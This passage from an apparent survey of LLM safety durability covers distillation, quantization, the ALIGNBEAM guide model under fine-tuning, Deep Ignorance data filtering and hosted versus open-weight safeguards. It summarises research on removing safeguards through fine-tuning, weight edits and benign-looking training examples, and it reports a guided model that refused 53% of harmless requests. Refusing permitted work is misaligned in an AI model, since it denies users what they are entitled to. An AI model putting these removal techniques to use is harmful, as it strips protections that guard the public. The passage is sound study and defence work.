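There is much less evidence about new versions and compressed copies. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) cites a large study in which further post-training and *distillation*, where a smaller model is trained on a larger one's text or output probabilities, both reduced safety. If the distillation data contains no harmful requests, the smaller model has little chance to learn how the larger one refuses them.

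Storing each weight with fewer bits is a smaller change, because the model keeps its layers and dimensions. Bonás and colleagues' 4-bit copy of Llama misbehaved less often than the original, but a result from one model isn't enough to establish a pattern. For a new version of a model, developers can reuse the safety dataset but have to repeat the training. Adding an old weight difference to a new version has worked mainly between closely related models, in tests of general ability.

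### When the target changes but the guide doesn't

Fine-tuning the target doesn't change a separate guide model, but it can still weaken the guide's influence, because the two models' predictions are mixed. In the earlier ALIGNBEAM example, the guide gave "I" 80% and "Sure" 5%, and equal mixing made "I" the likelier opening. If fine-tuning makes the target 99% certain of "Sure", the mixed score for "Sure" becomes 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.52, while "I" scores about 0.40. ALIGNBEAM would still begin one of its three replies with "I", and the judge could choose it, but a method that took only the likeliest token would begin with "Sure" and lose the refusal.

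A guide that reads the target's activations is less durable. The value filter described earlier was trained on one target's activations and replies, so fine-tuning that target could make the filter's estimates wrong without any visible error.

Chawla and colleagues tested ALIGNBEAM on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with a LoRA adapter for wealth management. The table gives the share of replies the judge models rated safe. Sorry-Bench covers many kinds of unsafe request, and the contextual part of HarmBench adds background material to each request.

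| Test | Original chat model | With adapter | With adapter and guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench, standard | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.2% |
| HarmBench, contextual | 98.4% | 90.3% | 100% |
| Sorry-Bench | 83.6% | 75.7% | 85.0% |
| WildJailbreak | 62.2% | 81.4% | 62.9% |

The guide more than made up for the losses on Sorry-Bench and contextual HarmBench, without retraining. But the adapter seems to have made the model safer on WildJailbreak, and the guide cancelled that gain. The guided model also refused 53% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. The test covers only mild damage, since the adapter had worsened the model's results by about eight points at most.

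### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

Interventions on a finished model mostly change how it uses its knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead tried to keep models from learning about biological threats. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, and removed related text from some of the training sets.

Their filter first searches each document for blocklisted terms. More than 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training set. A small classifier checks the rest and removes those it labels dangerous. Filtering used less than 1% of the computation needed for training, but still took 80 GPUs a day and a half. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more blocklisted terms, about 8% of the pretraining set.

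The researchers tested the models with WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice biology questions that experts chose as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse on the remaining questions than unfiltered models, with no apparent loss of other abilities.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models substantially resisted this, whereas earlier safeguards had typically failed within several hundred steps. One of the strongest of these, *circuit breaking*, trains adapters to scramble the model's activations on harmful text. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled it but had no effect on the filtered models. A few updates can make a model more likely to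 give an answer it has already learned, but they can't supply facts it never learned.

The protection isn't permanent. Each retraining attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and an attacker who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think good training data would be harder to get than computing power, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

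The filtered models could also use information in the prompt, and they answered questions about a relevant paper well when given its abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of safeguards withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. A model with a search tool could find such text by itself.

Filtering also seems to work for facts rather than tendencies. Other teams removed toxic or generally harmful text from pretraining, and their models were sometimes easier to attack after safety training. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, while a model can be rude or try to help with a crime without any special knowledge. Their own models had modest abilities and no chat training, so the results may differ in larger chat models.

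The same filter can be reused across model families because it works on text, but each new family needs its own pretraining run on filtered data to get the protection.

### Hosted models and public weights

Durability depends as much on who controls the model as on the intervention.

| Safeguard | Hosted by a provider | Public weights |
|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | Provider can retest and repair each customized model | Users can train it away |
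| Steering vector | Provider can add it to every request | Users can leave it out |
| Weight edit | Provider can reapply it after fine-tuning | Users can train over it |
| Guide model | Provider can run it on every request | Users can run the target alone |
| Filtered pretraining data | Provider can also control search and documents | Users need new data or supplied text |

Anyone who holds the weights can also remove refusal by editing them directly. Developers can't recall copies already downloaded, so a better safeguard protects only those who choose to install it. For models with public weights, vectors and guides therefore mainly help operators who want a safe service, and do little to stop someone from running an unsafe one.

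Hosting a model doesn't preserve its safeguards if customers can fine-tune it, as the results with GPT-3.5 Turbo showed. Screening the training data for harmful text isn't enough either. Qi, Zeng and colleagues wrote ten examples that contained nothing toxic but taught the model to put obedience first, and these also removed most of its safeguards. But the provider controls the training procedure and the finished model, so it can constrain updates to the opening tokens, add safety examples, test the result before releasing it and keep a guide running afterwards.

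A provider can even use a filtered model's ability to learn from its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive biology in a separate database that the model can consult only for trusted users. If the weights are public, however, anyone could connect the model to their own database.
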